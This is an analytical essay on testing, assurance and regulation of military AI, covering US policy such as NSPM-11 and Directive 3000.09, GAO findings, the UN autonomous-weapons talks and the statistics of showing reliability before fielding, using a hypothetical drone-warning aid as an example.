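President Trump gave testing a firmer place five months later, in the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), a memorandum of 5 June also known as NSPM-11. It replaced the Biden administration's National Security Memorandum 25. The accompanying fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), calls the older memorandum outdated and burdensome.

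The new policy has four pillars: adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. Under assurance, national security agencies must ensure that all AI they adopt is designed to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. They must also carry out "rigorous" security and functionality measures, including testing, evaluation, validation and verification. This requirement is in tension with the January strategy, which lists testing among the blockers. The two are compatible if the board removes only duplicated or pointless tests, but neither document explains how to identify them.

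The White House defines reliability as performing as required, without failure, under given conditions. It defines robustness as maintaining "a level of performance" in varied circumstances, including outside intended operating conditions. This definition of robustness is looser than the European Defence Agency's. Under it, an aid that displays "unknown" for a paraglider could pass or fail depending on the level set.

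The four qualities do not include traceability, one of the Pentagon's five principles of 2020. Controllability partly makes up for this because it is hard to achieve without records. The memorandum defines it as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action, though the records needed for this do not have to cover the training data.

The assurance pillar also requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company or adversary can disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. For the aid, this would rule out a remote shutdown during a contract dispute or an unannounced overnight update. Such an update would make the base's test results out of date without anyone there knowing, so the rule serves reliability as well as security.

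Trump gave defence and intelligence leaders 120 days, until 3 October, to submit the missing standard methods for testing national security AI to two White House offices for review. The methods are to be published only "where appropriate", so they may remain classified. Officials also had to plan an AI test range, if Congress provides the money. The timing is awkward for advocates of fast fielding, since Hegseth set the 30-day target for new models almost nine months before the standard test methods were due.

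### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, usually called Directive 3000.09, sets separate rules for autonomous weapons. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the first version in November 2012, and the department last updated it in 2023.

The 2023 version requires rigorous verification and validation of hardware and software, followed by realistic developmental and operational tests. These have to provide sufficient confidence on several points:

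- The weapon works as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures.
- It completes an engagement within the time and area that the commander intended, and otherwise stops or asks the operator for further input.
- It is robust enough to minimise both the chance and the consequences of failure.

When engineers change the software after operational testing, they must run regression tests to check that critical safety features still work. Most autonomous weapons outside a list of exempt categories also need senior officials' approval before formal development and again before fielding. The deputy secretary can waive that review when the military need is urgent, so the directive already provided a way to speed up fielding before the Barrier Removal Board existed.

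The directive requires designs to use technologies and data sources that relevant personnel can understand, audit and explain. This helps them trace how a system was developed more than how it reached a particular decision.

Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. The Pentagon does not appear to have published the update by October, so the 2023 text seems to remain in force. The directive is department policy, not a statute, and the public text of the January strategy does not exempt it from the board's power to grant waivers.

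The update could matter a good deal for software such as the drone-warning aid. If the aid aimed a gun, the directive would clearly apply, but a separate screen that only advises a crew may fall outside the definition of a weapon system. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* recommends closing this gap by treating the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* favours an update, though its title suggests a more cautious approach. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* raises a separate concern, that the existing directive lacks specific testing protocols for AI. A new definition would bring more software under the directive but would not establish how to test it.

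### GAO's evidence for faster testing

GAO's December 2025 report gives advocates of speed some independent support. GAO compared Pentagon test policies with the practices of companies that develop complex products quickly. Those companies involve testers early, test repeatedly during development, collect user feedback throughout, and use digital twins, virtual models of a product that testers can run many times. Pentagon policies for software and urgent needs contained some of these practices, but policies for the two purchasing routes that account for most weapons spending largely lacked them.

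The auditors also reviewed documents from eight weapons programs and found no evidence that any had used the practices. Officials from nearly half the programs had not consulted testers when writing their purchasing strategies. Air Force testers sometimes had to negotiate for an extra year to get data and models from a contractor. Staff at the Air Force Test Center said that testers had traditionally shared their findings only after signing the final report. A tester who noticed in March that the aid confused helicopters with drones might therefore not tell the contractor until September, after six more months of work on the faulty design.

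This evidence is a stronger argument for testing faster than for testing less. GAO wants testers to be involved earlier, see more data and test more often. Programs frequently blame their delays on problems found in testing, but the auditors trace many of those delays to unrealistic plans and describe testing as an early warning of problems. If a program skips a test, the defect remains and is found later, probably by troops using the system.

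The Pentagon agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one. MeriTalk reports that the Navy rejected a recommendation to revise its test policy. In November 2025 Hegseth ordered changes to weapons purchasing that included modern test infrastructure, simpler test requirements and less test oversight. GAO had already drafted its report and did not assess these changes. In June 2026 GAO found that purchasing policies still did not make iterative development a founding principle for all weapons programs.

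### Cuts to the independent test office

Critics of fast fielding point to cuts at the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, the independent office that oversees tests of whether new weapons work in realistic conditions. The Department of Defense memorandum *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (27 May 2025) limited the office to 30 civilians and 15 military staff and ended its contractor support within a week. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cited an internal review that had found redundant functions, and claimed the changes would save more than $300 million a year.

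The office later regained some posts. These are the authorised civilian positions in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report of 30 June with the same main title as the December one:

| Part of the office | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary | 19 | 4 | 5 |
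| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The number of programs under the office's oversight fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. The staff cuts were one of several causes. The number of programs per civilian post rose from about three before the cuts to just under four with the January 2026 staff. This seemingly modest increase does not account for the lost contractors or the programs that the office no longer oversees.

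Staff who assess individual programs told GAO that they had received more programs, programs outside their expertise, or both. They saw a greater risk that weapons would reach troops with undocumented shortcomings. A halt to one support contract also disrupted access to test data for about two months. GAO found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes, as Hegseth had promised, but had reduced the office's capacity for oversight. The auditors measured capacity and did not identify a faulty weapon that reached the field because of the cuts.

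The gap is widest in the "middle tier", a purchasing route designed to deliver weapons faster than the standard one. These programs fall outside the office's formal mandate, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). In February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 active middle-tier efforts, according to the Defense News copy of the article. Some of the office's staff feared that the services could choose this route to avoid certain tests. GAO made no formal recommendations, but asked Congress to consider whether the law should explicitly require oversight of such programs. Congress had also told the office to report on the effects of the reorganisation within 60 days of a 2026 spending law, but by May the office had missed the deadline.

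### The October 2026 report on responsible AI

GAO reported on 14 October 2026 that 29 of the 64 efforts listed in the Pentagon's plan for responsible AI were incomplete in April, according to Military Times. The division in charge had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February. A working council meant to help parts of the department solve shared problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and officials from four organisations told GAO that better collaboration could have helped them during that time.

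The January strategy cannot have caused all of this, because the council stopped meeting more than a year earlier. Officials gave other reasons, including work on guidance for generative AI. The figures show that the organisation was already struggling to meet its commitments when Hegseth told it to go faster.

The auditors also surveyed officials from ten parts of the department, each about one selected AI project. Some of the projects identify targets, process surveillance or support tactical decisions. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, an NPR story carried by the Arizona radio station KJZZ, reports their answers. Six of the ten said their teams had identified risks in using the project in an operational environment. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's responsible AI tenets, and three did not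 know whether anyone would monitor the project continuously after deployment.

The ten selected cases are not a representative sample of the more than 300 AI projects under way, so they do not show that 40 per cent of Pentagon AI departs from the tenets. Some of the ten were at an early stage, when a monitoring plan may not yet exist. Where an official answered "don't know", a colleague may have known. Most respondents had taken at least initial steps towards the tenets. The department set these out in a 2021 memorandum, and they do not bind projects as formal rules would.

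The answers about monitoring are still a serious problem for the case for fast fielding. A project that runs only short tests before fielding has to find the remaining errors by monitoring the system in use, or it is just doing less testing.

The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations to give the council a formal charter and to deal with the staff shortage. A GAO representative told NPR that the department had done neither by 22 October, and the department did not answer NPR's question about when it would. Officials had earlier told the auditors that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while the Chief Digital and AI Office was restructuring.

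### Evaluation capacity as a source of speed

Testing and speed may not conflict, at least for software that changes often. ExecutiveGov reports that GAO noted responsible practices allow faster adoption. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology similarly told Military Times that responsible AI should mean the same thing as operationally effective AI, because testing shows operators what a system can and cannot do.

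Suppose a supplier releases a new model every 30 days and a test team needs 20 days to check each one. The team keeps up, and every model reaches users within the target. If the department halves the team, each check takes 40 days and the queue grows with every release. Commanders then have to use old models, which the strategy forbids, or untested ones, which it encourages. Rehiring the testers would speed up fielding more than any waiver that kept the tests.

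The same holds for the drone-warning aid. A contractor with a labelled library of past approaches and an automated test bench could rerun every helicopter recording overnight. Without them, the contractor would need weeks to arrange new flights. Most of the cost comes before the first urgent update, so this kind of capacity is easy to cut in a year when nothing goes wrong.

More test staff will not help if each test has to wait for winter weather or a rare type of aircraft, and a large test office can add meetings without adding evidence. Advocates of fast fielding are right to ask which tests change a decision, but the department needs people who understand the tests to answer that question, and it has been losing some of them.

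### What evidence would vindicate either side

A staggered update would fairly compare fast fielding with full testing first. Of 20 similar bases, ten could receive a new version of the aid immediately and ten could wait for the full tests. If the early bases missed fewer drones than the others, and the aid gave them no more bad advice about crewed aircraft, the results would strongly support fast fielding for that kind of update. If the full tests then found a serious fault that the early bases had not noticed, those who want proof before fielding would have the better case.

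The Barrier Removal Board could generate similar evidence from its own waivers by having testers later run a sample of the waived tests on the versions that went into service. The board's decisions would look sound if many of these tests found nothing important, but even a few lethal faults would count heavily against them. Records of how long contractors take to fix faults that units report would also help, since the case for testing in use depends on quick repairs.

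Combat use alone is weak evidence that an AI system is reliable. NOTUS reports that the Pentagon has recently pushed to deploy AI-powered systems in large operations such as those in Venezuela and Iran. This shows that commanders were willing to use the systems, but not how often they were wrong or whether people caught the errors.

Some errors are also easier to see than others. If the aid labels a drone as a bird and the drone hits the base, the error is obvious, but if it labels a friendly helicopter as a drone and the commander overrules it, the only trace may be a log entry that nobody reads. A year without a known error would be weak evidence that the aid is reliable, because with ten crewed aircraft a month, an aid that wrongly advised engagement once in a thousand approaches would do so about once in eight years. Forces that want to learn from use therefore have to record near misses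 and find out afterwards what each object was.

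## The case for binding international rules

Advocates of binding international rules first argue that national policy is weak because the authority that writes a rule can usually also suspend it. Pentagon officials can waive many of the department's rules, including the senior review in Directive 3000.09, and British teams can tailor JSP 936. Civilian law does not fill the gap, since the EU's AI Act excludes military systems.

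The people most at risk from these decisions also have no part in them. If a base shoots down a light aircraft on the advice of the drone-warning aid, the people aboard may be citizens of another country, whose government never saw the test results. A treaty would give that government grounds to complain. It would also be harder to abandon than a policy, because a state normally has to give notice before withdrawing.

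Most of these advocates want to ban the weapons that are hardest to control and regulate the rest. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, wants states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). In a working paper for the UN talks, the ICRC (2026) also proposed limiting other autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature". Under this limit, they could attack a tank but not a school that soldiers are using as a headquarters, because only its current use makes the school a target.

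### Why the law requires a forecast

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, already applies to autonomous weapons. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) summarises an attacker's main duties, which are to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. To fulfil each duty, the attacker must know roughly what the weapon will do. For example, suppose the base connects the aid to a gun that fires without waiting for the crew.

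Distinction means attacking only combatants and military objectives. The commander who switches on the gun does not choose each target, so she has to judge in advance what it will fire at. If the gun mistakenly fired on one crewed aircraft in a thousand, that would mean about one mistaken attack in eight years, but if testing cannot rule out a rate of one in ten, there could be one every month. The law sets no acceptable error rate, but a commander who cannot tell which of these rates is closer to the truth has little basis for claiming that the gun distinguishes crewed aircraft from drones.

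Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage anticipated. Suppose an automatic gun defends a base against drones, and its stray rounds can land in a nearby village. In a month with 30 drones and 960 birds, a gun that fires at every drone and 1 per cent of the birds opens fire about 40 times. If it mistakes 20 per cent of the birds for drones, it opens fire about 220 times, which greatly increases the danger to the village without protecting the base any better. Commanders judge the proportionality of each attack, but a commander who leaves the gun switched on has to judge all those attacks in advance.

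Precautions include verifying targets, choosing weapons and methods that keep civilian harm low, and calling off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. A commander choosing between an AI-controlled gun and a crew with binoculars needs error rates for both, and she can call off an attack only if she notices the mistake before the gun fires.

The ICRC argues that unpredictable weapons undermine all of this. It contrasts them with a bullet, which follows a distinct and predictable path (*Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, Associated Press story in the Jamaica Gleaner, 2026).

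Unpredictability is a stronger reason for a ban than opacity. Enough testing can make up for a missing explanation, as the British ministry's policy assumes, but only while conditions stay similar to those in the tests. Without an explanation of how the network recognises a drone, nobody can predict how much new paint on the drone would affect the network's performance. A ban on every unexplainable system would remove some weapons with good test records, whereas a ban on weapons whose effects the user cannot predict would follow directly from the three duties.

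### Article 36 reviews and model updates

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, applies when a state bound by the protocol studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare. The state must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Reviewers of a gun, for example, would need to know its intended use and its test results. They could approve it with conditions, such as that it fires only out to sea.

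The article was written for weapons that change little after purchase. It does not specify whether a retrained model counts as a new weapon, but the purpose of the review suggests that it sometimes should. If the contractor retrains the aid on repainted drones, the gun will fire at a different set of objects, and the reviewers' conclusions about the old version may no longer hold. Cosmetic changes, such as a new font on the crew's screen, would not affect those conclusions.

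Under the *Rolling text* (2025), a working draft from the UN's Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS), states should review modifications that significantly affect how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or its anticipated effects. The rule is sensible, but often only a test can show whether an update has a significant effect. Reviewers could solve this by setting limits in the first review, such as a maximum error rate for helicopters. Engineers would then test every update, and lawyers would review the weapon again when a result crossed a limit or the weapon's use changed.

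Article 36 has other gaps. States conduct the reviews themselves and do not have to publish them. The United States and Türkiye are not parties to the protocol, although the United States reviews weapons as a matter of policy. It is also debatable whether the article covers software that only advises a crew. A treaty on autonomous weapons could settle some of these points.

### What the UN expert group agreed

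The expert group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The group met formally for 30 days between 2024 and 2026 and adopted its final report by consensus in early September 2026. Its task was to draft elements of an "instrument" without deciding whether it would be binding.

The December 2025 draft contained a version of the ban that advocates want. It prohibited the use of lethal autonomous weapons "if their effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited", as the law of armed conflict requires. Other measures covered much of a weapon's life:

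- States should test the weapon, including through realistic simulations of its use, and make sure that commanders and operators understand its limits.
- They should restrict its types of target, duration, area and number of attacks.
- They should make sure that the weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning during use.
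- They must have effective internal mechanisms for investigating and reporting incidents that may have broken the law.

Testing was recommended but not required. *Box IV* (2026), a statement by the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, called for the life-cycle measures to become legal requirements.

Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final report dropped references to design and development, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It attributes this weakening to certain states, including Russia and the United States. None of the last four words appears in the December draft, so they were probably added in a later one. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists versions from June, July and September 2026.

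Human Rights Watch campaigns for a treaty, so its account of the talks may be biased, but Austria gave a similar one. The UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a machine-made transcript of the preparatory meeting, shows Austria's delegate complaining about deleted paragraphs and about fundamental changes that a few delegations had proposed at the last minute.

Some of the substance remained. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, told the same meeting that the report includes measures to reduce risk at various stages of the life cycle. These rest on a requirement that people can understand the weapon's use and its anticipated effects in different circumstances, which is close to a requirement for predictability. On traceability, even the December draft did not require a weapon to keep a log, although it would be difficult to investigate an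 incident without one.

The talks also cover only part of military AI. The December draft concerns weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening. That description would cover the gun but not the advisory aid. SIPRI (2025), a peace research institute in Stockholm, warned that states may be missing a chance to align their policy discussions on autonomous weapons with broader ones on military AI.

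### The November 2026 Review Conference

The convention's parties met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do with the report. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed starting negotiations on a binding instrument. About 100 countries supported adopting binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters. Decisions under the convention require consensus, so one objection was enough to block the proposal.

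The compromise, reached early on 21 November, gives the expert group two more years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status. A binding protocol remains possible, but the conference did not commit to one. Some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", as the conference president explained in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Yeni Şafak reports the agreed verb as "develop", while the Associated Press reports it as "elaborate".

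Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement". The ICRC regretted the lack of an immediate mandate to negotiate and pointed to an October vote in a UN General Assembly committee, in which 163 states called for negotiations. An Assembly resolution, however, cannot force an opposing state to accept a treaty. This process is unlikely to produce a new binding requirement on the reliability of autonomous weapons before 2028, and states would still have to adopt and ratify it.

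### The voluntary alternative

States that do not want a treaty can point to the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023. Its terms on auditable methods and life-cycle testing closely follow the Pentagon's "traceable" and "reliable" principles of 2020. Under the declaration, states should also check that critical safety features have not degraded in systems that keep learning.

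The declaration is in some ways more useful for this subject than the UN text. It deals with auditing explicitly and covers decision-support systems, so it would apply to the drone-warning aid even without the gun. But the auditors are the state's own personnel, and a government that ignores the declaration breaks no law.

A separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) has also produced voluntary texts, including a Call to Action and a Blueprint for Action. At the third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only about a third of the governments present endorsed the final document, and the United States and China did not. Making the texts voluntary has therefore not been enough to get the leading military powers to agree.

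### Objections to a treaty

Russia and the United States argue that existing law is enough, according to The Straits Times' *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*. At the preparatory meeting, Russia's delegate saw no convincing case for further restrictions and said that autonomous weapons could reduce harm. The argument that existing law is enough has some force against the December draft, because the draft's ban on weapons with unforeseeable effects refers back to existing law. A state that obeys that law should already comply with the ban.

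Supporters of a treaty argue that general duties leave too much open. Two states could review the same gun under Article 36, one after 50 test flights and the other after 5,000, and both could claim to have met their obligations. Austria warned of a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations". A treaty would add most where it went beyond current law, for instance by banning the targeting of people, requiring testing or requiring reviews of major updates, but opponents are least likely to accept these provisions.

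Verification is a harder problem. A software update can turn a remotely piloted drone into an autonomous one, and an inspector could not see the difference from outside. Checking the drone's reliability would require access to the model and test data, which states guard closely. On the expert group's last day, according to a UN transcript, Türkiye accepted the text on the understanding that nothing in it required states to share source code or training data.

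Advocates can reply that the law of war has rarely depended on inspectors. The convention's protocol on blinding lasers, for example, bans a weapon without any inspection system. A treaty could require states to publish how they conduct reviews, or to report on incidents, so that other governments could see whether a state had a credible process. Those governments still could not confirm that a particular gun met its error limits, so the objection largely holds for reliability itself.

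Some governments also fear that rivals would cheat or refuse to join. Several European countries have recently withdrawn from the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines, citing the threat from Russia, which never joined it. This shows that governments can abandon binding rules too when they feel threatened. Advocates answer that the duty to protect civilians does not depend on the enemy's conduct, and that commanders have their own reasons to avoid a gun that may fire at friendly helicopters. The second point supports common testing standards better than it supports a ban on targeting people, since a reliable weapon that targets people might still give its owner an advantage.

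If consensus keeps failing, willing states could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as they did for the landmine ban in 1997. In den Bosch raised this possibility in March 2026 but described it as a risk. Such a treaty could be stricter, but it would probably not bind the countries developing the most advanced weapons.

### Applying the law through procurement

Governments can make their legal duties more concrete without waiting for a treaty. *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, a SIPRI study (Goussac and Boulanin, 2026), argues that purchasing is a good stage at which to apply these duties. A contract determines what the supplier must deliver and prove, and who answers for failures. The study recommends that buyers question whether they need AI at all, keep an independent ability to test suppliers' claims and make clear who is responsible for each decision. It also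 recommends that states publish their expectations of suppliers, including acceptable error rates, documentation and test methods.

The base's ministry could refuse to pay for the gun until the contractor had supplied its helicopter test results and the legal review was complete. The contract could also require the contractor to keep the training data and report every model change, so that lawyers would know when to review the gun again.

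Goussac and Boulanin drew on public documents, interviews and a closed workshop, but found it difficult to establish how states apply their commitments when they buy AI quickly. Ukrainian units can buy directly from an online catalogue of more than 1,000 products. The products reportedly go through a legal and ethical review, but few details of it are public. Britain's 2024 procurement model limits digital programmes to three years and equipment programmes to five, but includes no explanation of how the ministry's commitment to responsible AI fits into that schedule.

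One advantage of contract terms over the UN talks is that a single government can introduce them without anyone else's consent. It can drop them just as easily, so the paper also recommends making procurement part of the international discussions on military AI.

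## Whether reliability can be shown before use

Requiring proof of reliability before fielding, or a legal forecast of what a weapon will do, makes sense only if testing can provide either one. Advocates of fast fielding doubt that it can, and whether they are right depends in large part on arithmetic.

### How many clean trials a claim needs

Suppose the ministry will accept the drone-warning aid only if it labels fewer than one crewed aircraft in 1,000 as a drone. Testers fly helicopters and light aircraft past the sensors and count the mistakes. They need to know how many flights without a mistake would be enough to show that the aid meets this limit.

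Let p be the failure rate that the ministry wants to rule out, here 0.001. An aid that fails at exactly this rate has a 1 − p chance of getting one trial right, and a (1 − p)^n chance of getting n independent trials right. A worse aid has a smaller chance. If the ministry wants confidence C, an unacceptable aid must have no more than a 1 − C chance of passing by luck:

(1 − p)^n ≤ 1 − C

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives:

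n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

For an error rate of one in a thousand at 95 per cent confidence, the right-hand side is 2,994.2, so the aid needs 2,995 flights without a mistake. At that confidence, 3 divided by p gives a good approximation of this number. The last column below shows how long the base would wait to see enough aircraft at ten a month.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials for 95% confidence | Clean trials for 99% confidence | Wait at one base, for 95% |
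| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 | 2.5 years |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 25 years |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 | 250 years |

Passing at 95 per cent confidence means that an aid with an unacceptable failure rate would pass at most one time in 20. It does not mean that the aid has a 95 per cent chance of being good enough. A good aid can also fail the test. One that errs once in 10,000 flights, ten times better than required, has about a one in four chance of making at least one mistake in 2,995 flights. The testers could decide in advance to tolerate one mistake, but they would then need about 4,700 flights. If the contractor fixes the fault instead, the count starts again, because nobody has tested the new version.

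### When the count stops being valid

The formula assumes that the trials are independent, that they resemble real use and that the failure rate stays constant. Three thousand video frames of one helicopter are closer to one trial than to 3,000, because whatever causes the aid to fail in one frame will probably cause it to fail in the next. Three thousand separate flights, all on clear afternoons, provide little evidence of how reliable the aid is at dusk.

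An adaptive enemy can quickly make trials unrepresentative. Testers choose the mix of drones in a trial, but an enemy who finds a paint scheme that evades detection will use it every time. Drones painted that way could go from 1 per cent of the trials to all of the attacks, and the detection rate could fall from 99 per cent to zero without any change to the aid. Trial results are more dependable for crewed aircraft, because friendly and civilian pilots have no reason to make their aircraft look like drones.

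Drift has the same effect more slowly, as new birds, aircraft and buildings appear around the base. Retraining changes the system itself. Trials of the old version are still some evidence about the new one's reliability, but evaluators cannot count them as trials of the new version.

### Average and worst-case performance

Engineers can usually test a conventional machine at a few points and estimate what happens between them. An aircraft that handles well at 400 and 500 kilometres an hour will probably handle well at 450. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), written for government test teams, explains why such estimates often fail for machine learning. A tiny change in the input can produce a very different output, and the conditions that cause trouble may be scattered throughout normal use instead of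 at its edges. Standard test designs therefore tend to make such systems look more predictable than they are.

The Pentagon's remedy is to measure average and worst-case performance separately. Ordinary sampling can estimate the average. Testers search for the worst cases, using each result to choose the next test. If the aid's confidence drops when a helicopter approaches head-on, they might try the same approach at dusk, and then at dusk with the landing lights on.

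A search can find a dangerous failure but cannot show how often it will happen in service. A random sample can provide an estimate of the overall failure rate but may miss a rare fault that recurs every time a certain helicopter takes a certain approach. A project that uses only one of these methods leaves a large gap in its evidence.

Mathematical proof can help with some narrow properties. The Department of Defense cites Neurify, a tool that verified safety properties of a network with 10,000 neurons, although large language models are far bigger. Proofs also need an exact statement of what to prove. Engineers might prove that slightly changing the pixels in a particular image will not alter the aid's label for it, but they cannot define in pixels what every helicopter looks like.

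### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate aid can give mostly false alarms when hostile objects are rare. Suppose that it detects 99 per cent of hostile drones, gives a false alarm for 1 per cent of harmless objects, and works at a quiet base where one object in 500 is hostile. Of 50,000 objects, 100 are hostile and 49,900 are harmless:

- The aid raises 99 correct alarms (99 per cent of 100).
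- It raises 499 false alarms (1 per cent of 49,900).
- Only 99 of its 598 alarms, or about 17 per cent, are real.

At the busier base described earlier, where 30 objects in 1,000 were drones, about 75 per cent of the same aid's alarms would be correct. A supplier could accurately report the same detection and false-alarm rates to both bases, but a crew at the quiet one would soon learn that five alarms in six are false. Some crews there would stop reacting quickly, and others might fire at something harmless.

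For 90 per cent of alarms at the quiet base to be real, the aid could give a false alarm for only about one harmless object in 4,500. Showing a rate that low with 95 per cent confidence would require testing the aid on about 13,600 harmless objects without a false alarm. Birds are plentiful, so this is feasible if the recordings cover enough species, seasons and weather.

Precision is the share of alarms that are real, and recall is the share of hostile objects that are detected. Contractors can improve one at the expense of the other, so the buyer has to decide how much each matters. The Department of Defense gives the example of a chemical-agent detector whose maker earns a bonus for catching attacks. The maker would then train the detector with a heavy penalty for missed attacks, which could produce so many false alarms that troops could not use it. Common scores that combine precision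 and recall do not solve this, because they give both equal weight whatever the mission.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 23 March a Patriot missile hit a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to Kuwait and killed both crew members. On 2 April Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Patriot followed rules that engineers had written, so these were not failures of machine learning. Like the drone-warning aid, however, it had to classify approaching objects for a crew with little time.

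According to the British board of inquiry, Patriot classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The classification criteria covered many such missiles worldwide, and the board thought they should have been tighter and based on the known Iraqi threat. The Tornado did not answer the battery's electronic identification query, probably because its equipment had failed. The battery's crew had trained to react quickly and trust the system, and had about a minute to decide.

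A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, compared these errors with the amount of air traffic. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. The batteries observed so many friendly aircraft that even a very unlikely error could happen. The task force also criticised the performance of the identification equipment and recommended more operator control.

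Good results against ballistic missiles did little to predict either shootdown, because they measured detection and the fatal errors were false alarms. The Tornado case also supports the earlier concern about crews who depend on the screen. Training made that dependence worse by encouraging them to trust it.

### The case that testing cannot reach very low rates

Two papers from 1993 argue that testing alone cannot establish the very low failure rates that some systems need. One of them, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considers a target of the kind used in civil aviation, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. A system that just meets this target would fail on average once in about 10 billion hours, so testers running one copy would expect to wait about 1.1 million years for the first failure.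 With 10,000 copies they would still expect to wait 114 years, and a single failure gives only a rough estimate of the rate.

Fixing each fault and projecting the improvement forward can still require impractically long testing. Butler and Finelli applied this method to data from an experimental program whose failure rate had fallen from 98 per cent per input to less than 0.1 per cent as engineers removed six bugs. If the trend continued, the program would meet the target once engineers had removed 23 bugs. But the later bugs would appear so rarely that finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

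*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. If a program has run for t hours without failing, and there is no other reason to trust it, its chance of surviving a further s hours is t / (t + s) under the paper's model. After 1,000 hours without failure, it has only an even chance of lasting another 1,000. To have even odds of a million hours without failure, testers would need either to have already seen a million such hours or to have other strong evidence.

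Littlewood and Strigini also show that debugging quickly brings diminishing returns. By the 40th failure in tests of one command and control system, the running time was 22 times the average time between failures that the system had reached. This ratio rose to 70 by the 130th failure. Faults that cause frequent failures appear first, so each later fix takes longer to find and improves the system less.

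Neither paper rules out testing whether the aid makes no more than one mistake in 1,000. Butler and Finelli note that a system with infrequent inputs can be tested much faster than it runs in service. In their calculation, a system with ten inputs a second needs 1.14 million years of testing, while one with one input a day needs 1.32 years if each test takes a tenth of a second. The busier base sees about 1,000 objects a month, or one every 43 minutes, and a computer might replay each recorded approach in seconds. Getting thousands of varied recordings, and having someone confirm what each one showed, would be harder for the contractor than finding the computing time.

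Later work supports this narrower reading. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood finds that the reliability levels anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest". In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, written at Britain's defence laboratory, Ashmore (2014) argues that reliability can be quantified in at least one meaningful case, but that doing so is unlikely to be practical in every case. He adds that where quantification is possible, a team that merely follows a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

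Looking back after two decades in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) reject the idea that one numerical limit applies to all software. They accept that people could set a lower target at the start of a system's life, but regard that as a social and political decision about acceptable risk. Advocates of fast fielding can therefore defend early use as a risk worth taking, but they cannot claim that a short test has shown the risk to be small.

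### Evidence from earlier projects

A contractor with a good record deserves more trust than a new one, but a few successes add less than people might expect. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method that has succeeded in all n of its projects. If nothing was known about the method beforehand, the probability that the next project succeeds is (n + 1) / (n + 2). After eight successes, the next system still has a one-in-ten chance of missing its target. Combining such a record with failure-free tests of the new system helps, but not enough to justify claims of extremely low failure rates.

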